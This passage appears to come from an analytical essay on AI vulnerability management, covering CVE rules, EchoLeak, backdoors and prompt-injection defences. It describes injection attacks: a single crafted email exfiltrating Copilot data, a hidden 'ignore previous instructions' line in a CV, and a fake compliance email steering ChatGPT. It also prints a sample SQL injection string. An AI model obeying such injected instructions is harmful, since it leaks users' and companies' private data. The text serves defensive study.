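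An evasion attack, such as the altered photograph of the undamaged kettle, is much harder to treat as a vulnerability. The appliance company supplied only examples and never wrote down which arrangements of pixels count as damage, so the attack violates no written specification. The error comes from many weights acting together. Someone with the same photograph and model can reproduce the error, but a retrained classifier might give a different answer.

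NVIDIA argues that a model fooled by a hostile input is working as trained, and that the fault lies with the application that failed to detect or limit such inputs. It compares the model to a database under SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a badly written web form and the database correctly runs what the form sends it. The form's developer can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the customer's text to the database separately, but a developer who uses an image classifier has no equivalent way to recognise every hostile photograph. Attributing the flaw to the application therefore determines where the CVE number is recorded, but doesn't make the flaw easier to repair.

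NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberately poisoned models. If a fraudster has trained a backdoor into a model, the altered weights are a particular file that people can name, track and withdraw. Anyone who knows the trigger can reproduce the behaviour. But the backdoor may not be confined to a small group of weights that could be removed, and Bieringer and colleagues point out that finding a malicious training example doesn't prove that it caused the behaviour. The owner can replace the model with a clean one if one exists.

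The last case, EchoLeak, already has a CVE number, CVE-2025-32711. It was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's emails and documents. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* reports that an outsider could extract private data by sending a single crafted email. The attack got past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions and then its removal of suspicious links, and the victim did not have to click anything. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and no evidence of malicious use.

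EchoLeak violates the obvious policy that an assistant should not send a company's files to strangers. The failure can also be traced to several places, because the attack depended on a chain of flaws, some of them in ordinary software. Microsoft applied fixes on its own servers in May 2025 (Field Effect, *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2025). Yet Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called the attack a variant of one already seen in a dozen products. In each, injected instructions made an LLM fetch private data and put it into a web address belonging to the attacker. Vendors can close these routes one at a time, but the LLM's tendency to follow such instructions remains.

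| Flaw | Breaks a specification | Findable place | Reproducible | Fixable without loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash in TensorFlow | Yes | One function | Yes | Yes |
| Model file that runs code | Yes, where users expect only data | The loading software | Yes | Mostly |
| Evasion of the damage classifier | Only an implicit one | No | With the same model | No |
| Poisoned model | Usually | The file, but perhaps no part of it | With the trigger | Only by replacing the model |
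| EchoLeak | Yes | Partly | Until the fix | This route, but not the tendency behind it |

The claim that AI flaws cannot be patched is therefore true of the classifier and the poisoned model, but false of the library and the file loader. EchoLeak is an intermediate case. A vendor who makes this claim without specifying which flaws is wrong about many of the flaws its customers need to fix.

### What it means to repair a model

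The most thorough repair is to retrain the model on corrected data, which can be expensive. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, recount that OpenAI found a bug affecting GPT-3 but decided it wasn't critical enough to justify retraining, which would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. The price of training a model of that size has surely changed since, but developers face the same choice whenever retraining would cost more than the flaw.

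Retraining may also fail to fix the flaw. Lohn and Hoffman describe an image classifier that won a competition for resistance to evasion. Its developers trained it on more than a billion additional images, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%. Altered images still fooled it more than half the time. That result is at least four years old and shouldn't be taken to represent the best current defences, but ordinary patches rarely cause such a loss of accuracy. At the appliance company, a similar drop would mean fewer successful frauds but many more wrong decisions about honest customers. Lohn and Hoffman add that making a model resist one kind of attack can weaken it against another. A classifier that has become better at detecting hidden tanks might also become easier to fool into reporting tanks in an empty field.

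Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on new examples, is cheaper. A developer could show the support agent's LLM a few thousand malicious emails paired with safe replies. This may change weights that the LLM uses for other tasks, so the company has to recheck the agent's ordinary work as well as its response to those emails. For example, the agent might now refuse a legitimate refund because the customer used the word "override". If the model was poisoned, fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor, according to experiments cited in NIST's taxonomy.

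A guardrail does not change the model. It can be quick to install and easy to remove, but its main drawbacks are that it misses some attacks and blocks some legitimate messages. Under the CVE Program's current rules, bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection technique normally does not count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or badly implemented. By that standard, getting an email past Microsoft's classifier would probably not have received a CVE number without the data leak that followed.

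The fourth repair is to remove a permission. If the support agent can't open outside links, nobody can use a link to steal data through it, however the LLM behaves. An engineer can confirm the change by reading the code and testing it, and the model's accuracy doesn't change. However, the agent can no longer do the work that required the permission. Of the four repairs, this is the closest to classical security engineering and the only one whose effect on the attack is easy to establish. But it repairs the system and leaves the flaw in the model. It also does little for the damage classifier, because the classifier's only power is to supply a label, which is what the company wants it for.

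### Whether vulnerability reporting carries over

Bieringer and colleagues base their claim that existing reporting processes are "doomed to fail" for AI security on several differences of this sort, including secrecy. In ordinary software, they write, people can share and inspect the vulnerable part even when the program is someone's intellectual property. Reproducing a flaw in a model may require the model or its data, which owners keep secret. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that reporters instead identify the underlying cause and demonstrate it on a public model. For example, someone who discovers that a certain string makes a company's LLM repeat sensitive training data could show the same effect on an open model, and other providers could then test their own models.

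Secrecy seems a weaker objection than they suggest. Vendors have long issued CVE numbers for closed software, and the CVE Program has a special tag for products that exist only as hosted services. EchoLeak got a number even though Copilot is both closed and hosted. Secrecy does prevent independent checking, so a customer has to trust Microsoft that the fix works, as with any other hosted service. The appliance company's own damage classifier would normally get no number, because the rules advise against numbering flaws in products that were never publicly available. But the same advice applies to conventional software, such as a payroll program the company wrote for itself.

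Their point about shared flaws is stronger. An evasion attack may work on almost any model that accepts inputs, so readers learn little from a report that one more classifier is vulnerable. Bieringer and colleagues conclude that reports should record which known weaknesses attackers exploit, with details of the model and its use. NVIDIA starts from the same fact and concludes that assigning identifiers to individual models adds nothing. The Carnegie Mellon slides had already included the question of whether an identifier belongs to a machine-learning algorithm or to a particular model in 2021.

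CVE-2004-2761 is a precedent from cryptography. It concerns MD5, a mathematical function for producing short fingerprints of files, which became insecure as computers got faster and researchers found better attacks. There was no faulty line of code there either, because the flaw was in the function and affected every product that used it. But engineers could switch to a stronger function that did the same job, whereas no comparable replacement exists for the appliance company's classifier.

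The CVE rules also have a test for flaws that spread from one product to others that use it. If there is a secure way to use the underlying product, each application that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE number, and the numbers should also be separate when the answer is uncertain. If there is no secure way, the whole problem gets a single number. EchoLeak has its own number, and so does a prompt-injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing and editing code (the GitLab record is republished by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre). Separate numbers are right if a careful developer can use an LLM securely, or if nobody knows whether that is possible. If it is impossible, the rules would seem to call for one number covering prompt injection in general, which would be of little help to anyone deciding what to fix.

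Ownership of a flaw is harder to settle because bad behaviour may come from training data, reused weights or code, each of which may have a different owner. Inside companies, the AI team and the security team may each assume that the other is responsible. The CVE Program gives the supplier of a product the first chance to number a publicly disclosed flaw, and passes the decision to others if the supplier declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours. This rule determines who issues the number, but not whether the LLM's developer or the appliance company has to act on the flaw. Bieringer and colleagues would start with exact version numbers for models and inventories of the components in each AI system, both of which extend ordinary practice.

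They also doubt that reports will generalise. A vision system that confuses red with green is dangerous in a self-driving car but may hardly matter at a supermarket checkout that sorts apples, even if both use the same model. A report therefore has to describe the application in detail and still help people with quite different applications. They expect far more incidents than the present slow process could handle, because an attack can consist of a single input and there are hundreds of known ways to compute one. The system is already under strain, though for a different reason. Participants at a forum in July 2026 told the CVE Program (2026) that AI tools were producing more vulnerability reports than they could comfortably check.

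The disclosure timetable is perhaps the part of the ordinary process that fits machine learning worst. Ordinarily, a researcher tells the vendor about a flaw and waits an agreed time before publishing, so that the vendor can prepare a fix. If there may never be a fix, the purpose of the wait is unclear. Bieringer and colleagues propose that companies collect harmful inputs and release them in batches, which would give providers time to adapt and material for the next round of training. The idea is sensible, and it departs from the practice of issuing a patch for each vulnerability. It doesn't show that the older process is bound to fail, and elsewhere in the paper they say it is still undetermined whether gradual adaptation will be enough. One of them works at Palo Alto Networks, whose *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* argues for putting new AI vulnerability standards into the CVE Program.

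### How the weakness catalogue treats AI

The CWE catalogue has been adding AI-related material a little at a time. Its April 2026 edition lists 17 of its 944 weaknesses as relevant to AI, according to CWE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*. Thirteen of these are general software weaknesses that also occur in AI products, such as loading files unsafely. The catalogue treats "excessive agency", a common term for giving an AI agent too much power, as another name for running a program with unnecessary privileges, which violates the principle of least privilege.

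Only four of the 17 are specific to AI. They cover failure to handle inputs altered to fool a recognition system, failure to check a generative model's output, prompts built in a way that leads an LLM to confuse a user's text with the developer's instructions, and model settings that produce too many errors. None of the four covers poisoned training data. All four place the fault in a product that uses a model, which is close to NVIDIA's position.

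The entry on prompts also has limits. According to the CWE mapping advice that CIRCL reproduces, a different weakness may be the root cause of a jailbreak (an input that talks a model out of its restrictions) or of an indirect injection, where the root cause may be misplaced trust in the outside source. CWE's notes describe it as "still difficult" to tell common AI attacks from the weaknesses underneath them. This is a gap because the classical security vocabulary depends on that distinction. "Prompt injection" names an attack, and engineers have not yet agreed on a name for the weakness it exploits.

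CWE's maintainers nevertheless think AI researchers overstate the importance of where a flaw comes from. The catalogue mostly describes insecure behaviour, whether it results from design, code, configuration or learned data. On this view, a learned flaw needs a new entry, not a new kind of catalogue. Version 5.0, released in October 2026, goes a little further by letting entries refer to separate stages of AI development. CWE's *News & Events* (2026) explains that these stages don't always match the traditional stages of software development. The catalogue made the same allowance for hardware.

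### The comparison with Spectre

The best-known example of a flaw without a clean patch also comes from hardware. To save time, modern processors predict which instructions a program will need next and carry them out early. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work leaves traces in its fast memory. In a Spectre attack, a malicious program triggers wrong predictions and then measures small timing differences to work out secrets it has no permission to read.

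Like evasion, Spectre fits these criteria poorly. The processors returned the right answers, so they met their written specifications. The cause was a design feature common to almost all fast processors, and turning it off completely would have made them far slower. Lohn and Hoffman note that the fixes for Spectre and Meltdown, a related flaw, came slowly and reduced performance. Spectre still received CVE numbers, and vendors adopted various partial measures. Browser makers, for instance, made precise timing harder and moved websites into separate processes.

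Spectre is a strong precedent for using classical security to record and manage such a flaw, but a weaker one for repairing it. Engineers can explain how Spectre works step by step, say which secrets are exposed to which programs, and put barriers in the right places. They also know how to find a photograph that misleads a classifier, but they generally can't say which others would. An attacker also needs less access to exploit the classifier. Spectre usually requires running a program on the victim's machine, while the appliance company invites strangers to send in photographs.

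### Disclosure practice since 2021

Dempsey (2021) supported the extension view early on in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, which summarised work with Andy Grotto. Dempsey argued that existing disclosure policies should already cover AI, but wanted them to name it explicitly for a while because many people might not realise it was included. The CVE Program now does roughly this. Its rules forbid refusing a CVE number solely because of the type of technology, and list AI and machine learning among the examples.

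Lohn and Hoffman took a middle position the following year. They wanted to keep vulnerability disclosure but adapt it, because they expected ML patches to be partial and costly and many systems to remain inherently vulnerable. They wanted reports to put more weight on ways to reduce the risk, such as adding a second sensor or collecting training data more strictly, and to inform users as well as vendors. They worried about policies like the British government's, which did not disclose flaws in "vulnerable-by-design" software because it saw no benefit in fixing one flaw among many. Applying the same policy to ML could leave users unaware of the risks in many systems.

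They also expected responsibility to move from vendors to users, which so far has happened only in some cases. Copilot's customers did not have to do anything about EchoLeak, because Microsoft ran the service and could fix it for everyone. GitLab's record lists the affected versions and an update for each, as it would for any other bug. The prediction fits better where a company trains or adapts its own model, as with the damage classifier, because no vendor can then repair it remotely. They also thought that demonstration attacks on ML were too brittle to be of much practical use, and gave the example of a missile launcher painted to fool a camera, which still identifies it from one bad angle. That judgement has held up less well, because attacks on LLM assistants can be much simpler to deliver, as EchoLeak's single email showed, although this does not show how often criminals use them.

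Institutions have mostly treated machine-learning security as an extension of classical security engineering. In October 2025 the CVE Board (2025) discussed a draft guide from its AI working group on when AI flaws should get CVE numbers. The group said that most problems arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves. A month later, OpenAI (2025) published its policy as an organisation authorised to assign CVE numbers to vulnerabilities in its own products.

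Bieringer and colleagues have a stronger case on incident reporting, which is less developed. Of the nine collections they reviewed in June 2025, most drew on research papers and news stories, and only three took direct submissions. The largest, run by the OECD, held more than 4,500 entries, but it covers harms of every kind. The draft standards for AI incident reports build on an OECD format with 29 fields, including who was harmed and how. None of them focuses on the attacker or the weakness they exploited. If the appliance company's agent paid out a hundred false refunds, such a report would record the loss but could omit what another company would need to prevent the same attack.

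## Whether instructions can be separated from data

Many security engineers see prompt injection as similar to SQL injection, a web attack that is nearly thirty years old and has a reliable fix. The second premise in the case for a new discipline is that prompt injection has no such fix, because nobody can make LLMs reliably separate instructions from data. This is the strongest technical argument that something about ML security is new, and it depends on what the fix for SQL injection does.

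### How databases and processors keep them apart

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose the appliance company's website lets customers look up their orders by typing an email address. A careless developer writes code that pastes the typed text between two quotation marks in a ready-made command. If Ann types her address, the database receives this:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = 'ann@example.com'`

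It returns the orders with Ann's address. But an attacker can type `x' OR '1'='1` into the same box, and then the database receives this:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

The attacker's first quotation mark ends the address early, so the database reads what follows as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition holds for every row, and the attacker sees every customer's orders.

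A parameterised query prevents this by keeping the command and the customer's text apart. The program first sends a template with a placeholder:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?`

The database parses the template, which limits the command to searching one table and making one comparison. The program supplies the typed text as a separate value, and the database compares it with the stored addresses. It never parses that text as SQL, so a quotation mark in it has no special effect. The database treats the attacker's input as an email address and finds no match. The developer doesn't have to recognise attacks or predict new ones.

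Processors apply a similar rule to memory. A program with a buffer overflow copies input into a fixed-size space without checking that it fits. The excess spills into neighbouring memory, which can let an attacker plant machine code and redirect the processor to run it. Operating systems can now mark each region of memory as writable or executable, but not both. Input has to go into writable memory, so the processor will not run it as code.

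This rule has limits. Researchers from Google, NVIDIA, three universities and elsewhere note in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) that attackers learned to chain pieces of code already in executable memory. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) write in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that containing buffer overflows took roughly three decades of layered defences. So classical separation was sometimes slow and partial, but in both cases the machine had two ways of treating its input, and engineers could make it use the right one.

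### Why an LLM has no equivalent

The support agent's LLM receives the system prompt, the email and the order record as one text. In an assistant such as Copilot, the text also includes the user's request and any retrieved documents. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token in a table of vectors (lists of numbers). The word "refund" gets the same vector whether the company or a fraudster wrote it.

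In each layer of the model, a step called attention updates the vector at every position by adding a weighted sum of the vectors at that position and earlier ones, with weights that depend on what those vectors contain. The email and the system prompt therefore contribute to the same sum, which the model uses to produce the next token. Unlike a database, which parses the template first, the LLM has no stage that fixes what it will do before it reads the email.

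The text an LLM receives includes markers that show where, for example, the system prompt ends and a tool's output begins. Training encourages the LLM to use these markers but doesn't guarantee that it will. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much the markers matter. They put identical web text inside different markers and trained small classifiers to identify the surrounding marker from a model's internal activity. Then they gave the model passages written in the style of one role but marked as another. The classifiers' output mostly matched the style rather than the marker. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

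### The National Cyber Security Centre's argument

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks an LLM to score a job applicant's CV against the requirements. The applicant has hidden an instruction in the CV, perhaps in white text on a white page, to ignore previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. A human reader would see nothing unusual, but the LLM receives the hidden text as tokens like any others.

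David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, accepts that this resembles SQL injection, since the applicant's data ends up acting as an instruction. A parameterised query prevents SQL injection by making the database correctly apply the distinction it already has between commands and values. An LLM has no such distinction to enforce, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". He sees detecting attacks, marking untrusted text and training models to prefer real instructions as attempts to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it.

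David C would therefore treat the LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy", a variation on the classical confused deputy. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with an LLM they can only make attacks less likely and limit the damage. Some risk will remain, and a company that cannot tolerate it should perhaps not use an LLM for that task. He warns buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He also fears a repeat of the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after companies had built databases into websites without the known protections.

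David C is right that standard LLMs have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He is more cautious about whether training or a different design could produce a dependable one, writing of a "good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection properly. His argument supports both sides of the debate over whether machine-learning security is a new discipline. He tells experienced web security engineers that their instincts will mislead them, which suggests they need some retraining. But they already know his main remedies: restricting what the system can do, logging its actions, and deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

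### Marking untrusted text

The simplest way to separate instructions from data is to mark the untrusted text for the LLM. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft compared three ways of doing this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). One puts special symbols before and after the untrusted document. Another replaces every space in the document with an unusual character, so the marking runs throughout. The third encodes the document in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, which a capable LLM can decode as it reads. In each case, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the LLM not to obey anything marked.

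When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised unmarked documents, attacks hidden in them succeeded at least half the time. Putting symbols around each document cut the success rate by about half, replacing the spaces in the text with a marker character reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding the text reduced it to zero. But the 1,000 test documents all contained variations of one simple attack, an instruction to reply with a single keyword. Hines and colleagues warn that an attacker who learns the boundary symbols can insert them too, and that weaker models perform worse when the text is encoded.

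Google's researchers later tried a version of marking on emails given to its Gemini model, inserting a marker every eight characters. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in the phrases that trigger an attack. If that is generally true, marking garbles the wording of an attack rather than working as its designers intended, and it may do little to teach the LLM which text to treat as instructions.

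### Training models to rank instructions

Another approach is to train the LLM to prioritise some sources over others. OpenAI's current order, from highest priority to lowest, is system, developer, user, tool. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the acceptable responses by starting with all possible responses and working down the ranks. An instruction narrows the set if it is compatible with the ones above it; otherwise, the LLM should ignore it. The support agent could then honour a request for a $60 refund and ignore a demand for $900.

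To train this behaviour, Guo and colleagues had a second LLM write messages that conflicted with higher-ranked instructions, try them on the model in training, and revise them based on the results. A short program checked whether each response followed the higher-ranked instruction, and training rewarded those that did. For GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, average success across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Success against people who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The model became slightly less useful in ordinary conversation, winning 66% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 71%.

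This is a substantial improvement, but nearly 12% of the adaptive human attacks still worked. The rule may also accept instructions that the system prompt doesn't forbid, such as one to forward a customer's order history, because they conflict with nothing. Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults do the reverse, denying access unless someone has granted it. A developer can add a general ban on instructions from tools, but that loses some of the flexibility that makes ranking attractive.

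### Defining separation and building it in

Engineers cannot show that a model separates instructions from data without first saying what that means. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a definition based on moving one sentence. Let *s* be the task, *d* the data, and *x* an extra instruction, called the probe. A model *g* takes instructions and data as two separate inputs, and its separation score is

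$$\mathrm{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[D\big(g(s,\,x+d),\;g(s+x,\,d)\big)\big]$$

where *D* measures how much the model's outputs differ when the probe moves from the data to the instructions, and 𝔼 is the average over many examples. A model that simply joins its two inputs scores zero if the joined text is the same both times.

To estimate this in practice, they used probes with one-word answers. In one example, the task is to classify the mood of a paragraph about a failed product launch, and the paragraph ends by asking for the name of a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has followed the probe instead of analysing it. The score is the share of probes that a model leaves unanswered when they are in the data, counting only those it answers when they are among its instructions. GPT-4 scored only 20.8%, though a better prompt raised this to 95.3%. Further training of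 seven smaller models raised their average to 95.5%, but they then answered only half of the probes placed among their instructions, down from about two thirds. These models are now old, so the scores are less useful today than the definition.

Some of the same researchers then changed the model itself. In Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues' *ASIDE* (2025), the program tells the model which tokens are data, and the model rotates the vectors of those tokens by 90 degrees. "Refund" in an email therefore starts out with a different vector from "refund" in the system prompt. After ordinary training with no examples of attacks, separation scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than those of models that used only markers. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injection tests, but only from 45% to 36% on another. The model still followed some injected instructions even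 though a simple classifier could tell instructions from data with 100% accuracy from the model's first layer onward.

A defence therefore has to do more than label the text. *LTBD* (2026), an October proposal that trains only four marker tokens and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, starts from the same observation. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) had gone further in September with *Origin Is All You Need*. Their design labels each token as operator instructions, the model's own earlier output, user input or outside content. A learned adjustment inside attention then strongly reduces how much the model's own output draws on outside content. They report near-zero attack success on four sets of injections, with usefulness close to that of the unmodified model. The defence also withstood attacks they optimised with full access to the model's weights.

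These are probably the most encouraging results so far. The design still handles untrusted text differently from a parameterised query. A database only compares the customer's text with other text, but an LLM has to work out what the email means, using the same layers it uses to follow instructions. If attention to the email dropped to zero, the agent could not answer it. Training sets the strength of the reduction, so the evidence that it is strong enough comes from tests. Persistent attackers have got past earlier defences that did well in tests.

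Pant and colleagues argue that no such defence can be perfect. Suppose someone sees one of the model's internal vectors and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with even odds beforehand. The best possible guesser is wrong with probability

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if both sources produce the same vectors equally often and 1 if they never produce the same one. With a TV of 0.98, the guesser is wrong 1% of the time. At the input some overlap is certain, because both sources use words like "the". Pant and colleagues add that untrusted text flows into the computations that decide on tool calls, and that finite training cannot cover every way of disguising a message. They conclude that a model of this kind cannot guarantee that disguised wording will never change what it refuses or which tools it uses.

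This theorem has a limited scope. For the deeper layers, where vectors also reflect context, Pant and colleagues assume that the sources overlap instead of proving it. The result rules out a guarantee but doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. It also doesn't apply to models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate parts, or to systems where ordinary code authorises each action, such as the appliance company's payment service. The premise is true of the LLMs that companies use today, but the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that nobody could ever build a language model that reliably separates instructions from data.

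### Why useful agents must follow some instructions they find

An LLM that never followed an instruction in text marked as data would make a poor support agent. A customer might write, "Please refund the kettle, not the toaster, and ignore my message from yesterday." This text is untrusted, but a good agent would follow its instructions within the company's rules. Zverev and colleagues' definition treats any instruction in the data as something to leave alone, which is clearly right for the question about crows but wrong for the refund request.

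*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives other examples. An agent may have to learn from a web page how to use an unfamiliar service, or follow links it finds there. People also extend agents with tool descriptions and instruction files that others have written. Users often give vague instructions and expect the agent to discover the remaining steps as it works. A strict ban on following instructions in data would stop many prompt injections but also remove much of the reason for using an agent.

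Companies need a rule for what untrusted content has the authority to change. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that an LLM should be able to read such content for information without letting it change the LLM's goals, permissions or tool policies. This is a better target than strict separation, though someone still has to decide which instructions supply details and which change the goal. "Send it to my new address" could be either. Classical security has a partial counterpart in control-flow integrity, which restricts where a running program may jump next. But control-flow integrity relies on knowing the program's legitimate paths, and agents have no equivalent policy yet.

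Even perfect separation would leave some attacks possible. A web page that lists a false bank account for a supplier can lead an agent to misdirect a payment without giving it any instruction. Parameterised queries have the same limit, since they don't prevent a database from storing a false address.

### The confused deputy

Supporters of the extension view can reply that security engineers have dealt with confused deputies for decades. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) introduced the term, describing an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let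 it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from both the user and its own licence, with no way to specify which it was using. His solution was to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant access to it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass on.

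The harm is comparable because a false refund depends on the company's authority, which the fraudster never had. Hardy's solution also partly applies, since the company could give the agent a capability that covers only the order in question.

Capabilities solve the confused deputy problem for the compiler because its code already separates the two jobs, with one routine for statistics and another for debugging output, so each routine can use the right capability every time. An LLM agent with one capability from the company and another from the customer has no such fixed routines to determine which one it uses, and a persuasive email might lead it to use the company's. Capabilities help most when the agent doesn't hold the dangerous one while it reads the email.

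### Phishing and gullible employees

Companies employ people even though they too can be tricked into following an attacker's instructions. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) treats prompt injection as a form of social engineering, the manipulation of people into breaching security. One attack on ChatGPT was a friendly email about a company restructuring. The email said that the assistant was fully authorised to retrieve an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system. In a test where the user had asked for research on the day's emails, the attack worked half the time. OpenAI says filters usually miss such attacks because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It recommends asking which controls would apply to a human employee in the same position. For example, a company that lets support staff issue refunds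 caps the amounts because it expects some customers to deceive staff.

This is a good argument about what to build, but it is weaker as reassurance, and it comes from a company that sells agents. Fortune (December 2025) quoted OpenAI as saying that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The Decoder, a technology news site, called the comparison with scams misleading.

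Deceiving an LLM agent differs from deceiving an employee in at least three ways. A message that deceives one copy of an agent will probably deceive many others, whereas a company's employees don't all fall for the same trick. An attacker can privately test thousands of messages on a similar LLM, but an employee who gets a second strange email may report both. And a human recruiter would never have seen the hidden line in the CV.

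Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, argue that people also judge requests better than LLMs do. They imagine a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger and then asks for the contents of the cash drawer. A worker would refuse, drawing on instinct, social norms and the restaurant's procedures, and would ask a manager if something felt wrong. People can be fooled too, as when a caller posing as a police officer persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search their staff. But Schneier and Raghavan think current LLMs are far more gullible, and say nobody knows whether an LLM that receives commands and untrusted text through the same channel could be immune to prompt injection. Companies can therefore borrow the controls they use against phishing, but an agent will probably need tighter ones than an employee would.

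### Browsers and untrusted code

Web browsers are the best classical precedent for safely following instructions from untrusted sources. They run code from websites the user has never visited, without having to decide whether each script is malicious. A site can declare which sources its scripts may come from, and can put outside content in a restricted frame that limits what that content can do to the rest of the page. This shows that a system can accept new instructions without giving them all of its authority, as a useful agent must.

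Browsers and LLM agents differ in where their instructions come from and how they process them. A script usually comes from a known web address over an authenticated connection, and the site's owner chose in advance to include it. An agent may find an instruction halfway through a document, and its user often cannot say beforehand which documents it will need. A browser can also keep two scripts in separate frames, whereas two documents in an LLM's input go through the same attention step. A company could copy the browser more closely by running a separate LLM for each source, with its own permissions, but it would then need a safe way to combine their outputs.

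## What testing can show about a defence that works only most of the time

The third premise in the case for a new discipline is that nobody can give proper assurance for machine-learning defences. Classical security engineering sets a high standard for assurance, but it has accepted imperfect filters for decades, so the premise could be true without distinguishing ML security from it.

### Specifications, proofs and hard problems

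The appliance company's refund limit is among the simplest cases for classical assurance. Its specification is one line, and the code treats every amount over $100 the same way, so a few tests on either side of the limit are good evidence about untested amounts. For more critical mechanisms, such as the core of an operating system, engineers have sometimes proved mathematically that the code meets its specification for every input.

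Cryptography relies on a probabilistic guarantee, because an attacker might always guess the secret key. But a 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Attacks cleverer than guessing may exist, so for many schemes cryptographers state an assumption, such as that nobody with a feasible amount of computing power can factor a sufficiently large number. They then prove that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve that problem. Other people can attack the assumption directly, and everyone knows what would refute it.

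A trained guardrail has none of this support. Nobody has written a full specification of a malicious email, because whether "ignore my message from yesterday" is an attack depends on who wrote it and why. An engineer who tests one wording learns little about how the guardrail will handle another. The guardrail's security doesn't rest on a hard mathematical problem either. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish cryptographic hardness from a defence that an attacker can break with a few days of computing on graphics processors, and they would not count the second as real computational security.

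In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) locate the problem in the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold. They compare it to a processor whose rule against running data as code works only with some probability. If a reference monitor, the trusted mechanism that checks every requested action against the policy, refused 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker would exploit the other 1%. They think provable defences would be challenging, and perhaps impossible, to build on such a base.

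Randomness is only part of the problem. Many guardrails give the same result every time for the same email, but this consistency doesn't help much because the company still has no way to know the result for emails that nobody has tested.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a guardrail stops 99% of malicious emails and a fraudster sends 100 of them. If each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one does is

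$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Real attempts are not independent. Suppose the guardrail catches every malicious email in 99 of 100 writing styles and misses every one in the last style. It stops 99% of a sample spread evenly across the styles. A fraudster who picks one style at random and sticks to it has a 1% chance of getting an email through, however many he sends, while one who tries every style is certain to succeed. The protection that a 99% catch rate provides therefore depends heavily on how the attacker searches.

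Measurements on Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, show that a defence that stops most single attacks can still fail against repeated ones. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the security firm Gray Swan found that strong injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The most likely explanation for the difference is that some test scenarios were much harder to attack than others, so mostly hard ones were left after the first few attempts.

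The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that injections against the later Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Extra safeguards reduced the rate at the 200th attempt to 57.1%. To interpret a vendor's percentage, a buyer needs to know both the setting and the number of attempts.

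### False alarms

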